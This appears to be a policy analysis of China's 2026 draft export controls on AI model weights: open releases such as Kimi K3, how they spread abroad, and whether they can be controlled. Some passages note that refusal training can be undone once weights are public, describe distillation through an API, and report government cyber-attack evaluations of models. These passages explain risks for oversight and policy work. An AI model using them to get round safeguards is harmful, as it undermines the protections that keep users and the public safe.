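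The registration form is poorly suited to open models. It has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export, and exporters should normally file separately for each recipient. A company that posts a free file for anybody to download has no good answer for most of these fields.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 23 October. English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, quotes a translation saying the companies "obtained" the rights to do these things, but the Chinese wording means only that they completed them. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

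MiniMax's registration covered "some recently released and upcoming models", for both open release and licensing abroad, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The word "upcoming" suggests that a company can register a model before it is ready and need not delay the launch, which is encouraging for developers. It is less clear why MiniMax registered models it had already released, since the exclusion should have applied if their weights were public. Perhaps some of them were closed, or the company was being careful.

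The founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad told the same newspaper that small companies used to guess what the rules allowed and play safe, but now had an example to copy. A stockbroker's analyst thought the registrations would reassure foreign customers who had been holding back. Both spoke anonymously, and both may gain if foreign sales grow. The new duty did not stop releases by two prominent developers in its first week. However, the registrations do not show how quickly the ministry would issue automatic licences, and the ministry had strong reason to make the first cases go smoothly.

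### Openness, the Global South and who holds the tap

The ministry presents the draft as favouring openness. Besides open releases, the spokesperson offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. The offer on chips contradicts the July idea of barring foreign firms from making advanced chips to Chinese designs.

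The spokesperson also said that China supports capacity-building in the Global South, and promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson gave no details, and developing countries outside WAICO got only the general statement of support. The promise would add little for open models, which anyone can download once they are released, whether or not their country is a member. It could matter to a member government that wanted to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers, because that export would otherwise need an ordinary licence.

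This preference weakens one of Yuyuan Tantian's arguments for the draft. The account contrasts China's "non-discriminatory" technical standards with American policy, which it says sorts countries by sensitivity and political camp. The thresholds are the same for every destination, but making exports easier for members of an organisation that China founded also sorts countries, though more mildly.

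Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites unnamed Chinese analysts who defended the draft as routine. They argued that China used to depend on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it has to update the catalogue to keep core technologies from flowing out. Companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules, they added. This reasonably explains why a country with more technology would have a longer list, but not why the list should include models that companies are about to give away.

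In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow of open models, though it is not doing so now. She thinks a shut-off would hurt the Chinese industry and be even worse for the start-ups and research institutions around the world that chose Chinese models over Silicon Valley's.

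Yuyuan Tantian largely supports her view, although it set out to calm such fears. It describes the controls on a few technologies as less important than turning export management into a "national capability" that officials can operate with precision, including by identifying and cutting off transfers that threaten national security. The draft would bring new flagship releases into that system by treating a public download as an export, which was doubtful under the old rules, and requiring the company to file before it publishes. If officials later wanted to hold a model back, they could stop making the licence automatic, without adding anything to the catalogue.

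## Whether open weights can be controlled at all

If the ministry started refusing licences, it could hold back only unpublished models. Until a company uploads its weights, officials can tell it to wait, change the model or keep it closed, and a company based in China has to obey. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a release, by legal or other means. He infers that the government did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. After the upload, officials have less power, but they can still influence which foreign companies sell access to the model and who gets its successor.

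### How Kimi K3 spread

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, Beijing could still have cancelled the release of the weights. In that time, British and American government testers also ran a preliminary safety test and published the results on 23 July.

Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face late on 27 July. Nearly 3,700 developers were waiting half an hour before the release, and the model's page collected more than 4,000 likes in its first 30 minutes, according to Li Yutong (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of software it had used to train K3, so foreigners received some of its know-how along with the weights.

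Foreign hosts had prepared in advance. On the day of the upload, Simon Willison counted seven providers selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access, most of them at Moonshot's price (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). From then on, foreign customers could use the model without sending data to China.

Other people soon modified the files. By 29 July, hudabey had converted them to a format for a different family of software (*Kimi K3 GGUF*, 2026), and that version later showed 174 downloads in a month. Users on the page for Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* pointed one another to a 555-gigabyte compressed copy, about a third of the original size. Another user, DD54, reposted Moonshot's documentation under a separate account (*Kimi K3*).

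An order to delete K3 would now remove little more than Moonshot's own page. Hugging Face could take down the other versions, but it could not delete copies that users have already downloaded.

Smaller models spread much further than K3. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models and over 300,000 models derived from them by others, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one user can download a model many times. The derived models matter more here, because a ministry that wanted to withdraw Qwen would have to find all of them too.

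The developer also loses most of its safeguards when it releases a model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer watch for misuse or repair weaknesses, and that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. If Beijing wanted Moonshot to make a model safer, leaving dangerous material out of the training data would probably last longer than refusal training, since an attacker would have to find that material and teach it to the model.

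### Updates, licences, hardware and weaker versions

The most obvious control Beijing still has is to block the release of the next version. In early November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which it had trained further for coding, financial research and long tasks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the October draft's size limit, and officials evidently did not stop its release. If they had, foreign developers would have missed those improvements but kept K3. Blocking the release would have hurt a hospital that needed a correction to K3 more than a hacker for whom K3 was already good enough.

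Moonshot tries to keep some control through the licence on its *Kimi-K3* page. Anyone may copy, modify and sell the model, but a company that sells access to it must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Alibaba set a similar condition for Qwen3.8-Max, with a threshold of $50 million.

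In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not yet agreed on how to audit usage.

These agreements would give Beijing some influence over the big foreign hosts, since it could tell Moonshot not to sign. Without an agreement, a large cloud company would probably drop the model rather than risk a lawsuit. But a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff doesn't need an agreement, and criminals would probably ignore the requirement. The licence doesn't exclude any country, and no clause lets Moonshot withdraw permission from users who follow its terms.

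Contracts with Chinese companies give the US government influence because they are much easier to forbid than the use of downloaded weights. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, thinks it unclear whether American courts would let the government ban merely using downloaded weights, because a download could count as exempt "information". To forbid a contract, the government could, for example, put the Chinese company on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

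The cost of hardware keeps most people from running K3 themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Zhang Fengjing (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, estimates that the cheapest setup costs 2 million, presumably yuan. Zhang argues that the release really benefits the companies that supply computing power. One hobbyist in the discussion on Unsloth's page ran the model on a secondhand server at a little over one token (a piece of a word) per second. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated cyberattack, and using all of them at that speed would take about three years.

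However, hardware is no obstacle to a foreign government or a large company, and everyone else can rent it. AISI estimated that a full attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices. A host can monitor its customers for attacks, but an attacker could look for a careless host or rent bare servers and install the model there.

A company can also publish a weaker model and keep the strong one, so that foreigners never receive the weights that contain the best capabilities. Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-27B runs on consumer hardware and, once compressed, on a laptop. But small models improve quickly. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). If that pace has held, a rule that allowed only laptop-sized releases would delay the spread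 of a capability by about a year.

### What leaves through an API

Foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights stay in the country and they never see them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is imperfect, but making it doesn't require repeating the research behind the strong model. According to the documentation that DD54 reposted, K3's API returns the text of the model's reasoning as well as its answers, which gives an imitator more to learn from.

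American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture (Reuters reports both sides). If the officials are right, Moonshot copied some of Fable's abilities even though Anthropic never released the model's weights.

The October draft exempts API access, so it leaves the same route out of China open. A company can make distillation harder by limiting each customer's queries and closing suspicious accounts, but it can't retrieve answers it has already sold. The ministry may not mind much while Chinese models trail American ones, since the leading developers have less to learn from them. Developers in countries behind China have more to gain, and China has promised to help them.

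### The American rule of January 2025

The United States faced the same problem in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its export controls in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A companion BIS notice (2025) describes the target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the control did not cover weights that were freely available to the public.

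The limit also moved, because the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting what everyone can already download. The Chinese draft's limits on size and computation are fixed, but its top-ten test moves as rivals improve.

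Under the rule, an American company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The Chinese draft has the same odd result for the bank in Jakarta, but it also requires a company to file before an open release, which the American rule did not.

Officials never enforced the control on closed weights, so it gives no evidence of how well such a control works. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department also promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

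### What could make Beijing stop a release

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to act against open models for helping dissidents, although many people expect it to. With or without AI, a dissident who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights, and the best models need expensive hardware. An export control would be a poor remedy in any case, because it wouldn't stop Chinese users from getting the models in China.

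Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. A Chinese model that made attacks much easier could endanger China's own systems, and a disaster traced to it could bring recriminations like those that followed Covid. But China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. He therefore expects officials to consider who could use a new model, and with what resources, rather than its test scores alone.

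The test of K3 by the British and American governments' AI institutes supports his view that the danger was still tolerable in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had done so six or seven times.

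The testers also asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41. RANE's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos was about finding flaws, and these results suggest that Chinese models were much further behind at exploiting them.

Even so, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap between what an attacker could get from K3 and from the American models was smaller than the gap in scores. The simulated network had no defenders, so all the scores look more alarming than they are.

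On 29 October Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. At that price an attacker no longer needs great resources, although Epoch's researchers also supplied their own expertise. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro about a week later, so the report did not lead to a general halt in releases.

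The risk of biological and chemical weapons could also change minds in Beijing. Webster suggests that a laboratory demonstration might be enough to alarm the leadership. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with possible harmful uses and the model refused none of them. Webster stresses that officials could respond without banning releases, for instance by having developers remove dangerous information from the training data or train models to refuse. Only removing the information offers much protection once the weights are released.

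Several Chinese experts told Webster that a country slightly behind in AI has time to learn of dangers before its own models reach them. If advanced AI turns out to be dangerous in an unexpected way, American labs should find out first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. The amount of warning depends on the size of the gap, for which Webster used the Silicon Valley estimate of roughly six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka calculated a shorter gap from general benchmark scores.

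| Estimate | Abilities measured | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the tests used. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too short. The cyber estimates are more relevant for Beijing, and they put the gap at about half a year.

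That is enough time to stop a release, but American experience may not provide the warning that the Chinese experts expect. American labs keep their strongest models closed, monitor their use, and can ban users, so nobody learns from them what happens when anyone can run such a model without safeguards. The first country to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos will be the first to see the effects, and on current trends that country is likely to be China.

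### Alibaba closed its best models without an order

The closed version of Qwen 3.6 was part of a pattern. From late 2025 Alibaba kept its top Qwen models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The newsletter AI Central reports that Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable for paying customers. Nobody has reported that an official asked for this, but the result was close to what a strict control would have produced, with foreigners downloading the small models and paying for access to the strong ones.

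Alibaba changed course two weeks after K3 came out. On 12 August 2026 it published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model behind Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a Max model, according to Ifeng Tech's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes the decision to competition from other Chinese companies, which had won customers with cheap open models.

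The timing makes it hard to attribute either decision to the government. Alibaba began closing its best models months before the reported talks on limiting foreign access, in which it took part, and it opened one about a month after news of the talks. It may have rushed to release the model before any limits took effect, but competition is enough to explain the release.

Alibaba still holds back part of Qwen3.8-Max, since its own cloud version has features for business use that the published weights lack. In September the company released an upgraded version with further training for coding and office work (TechNode, *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot*, 2026), so the August weights are no longer the latest version.
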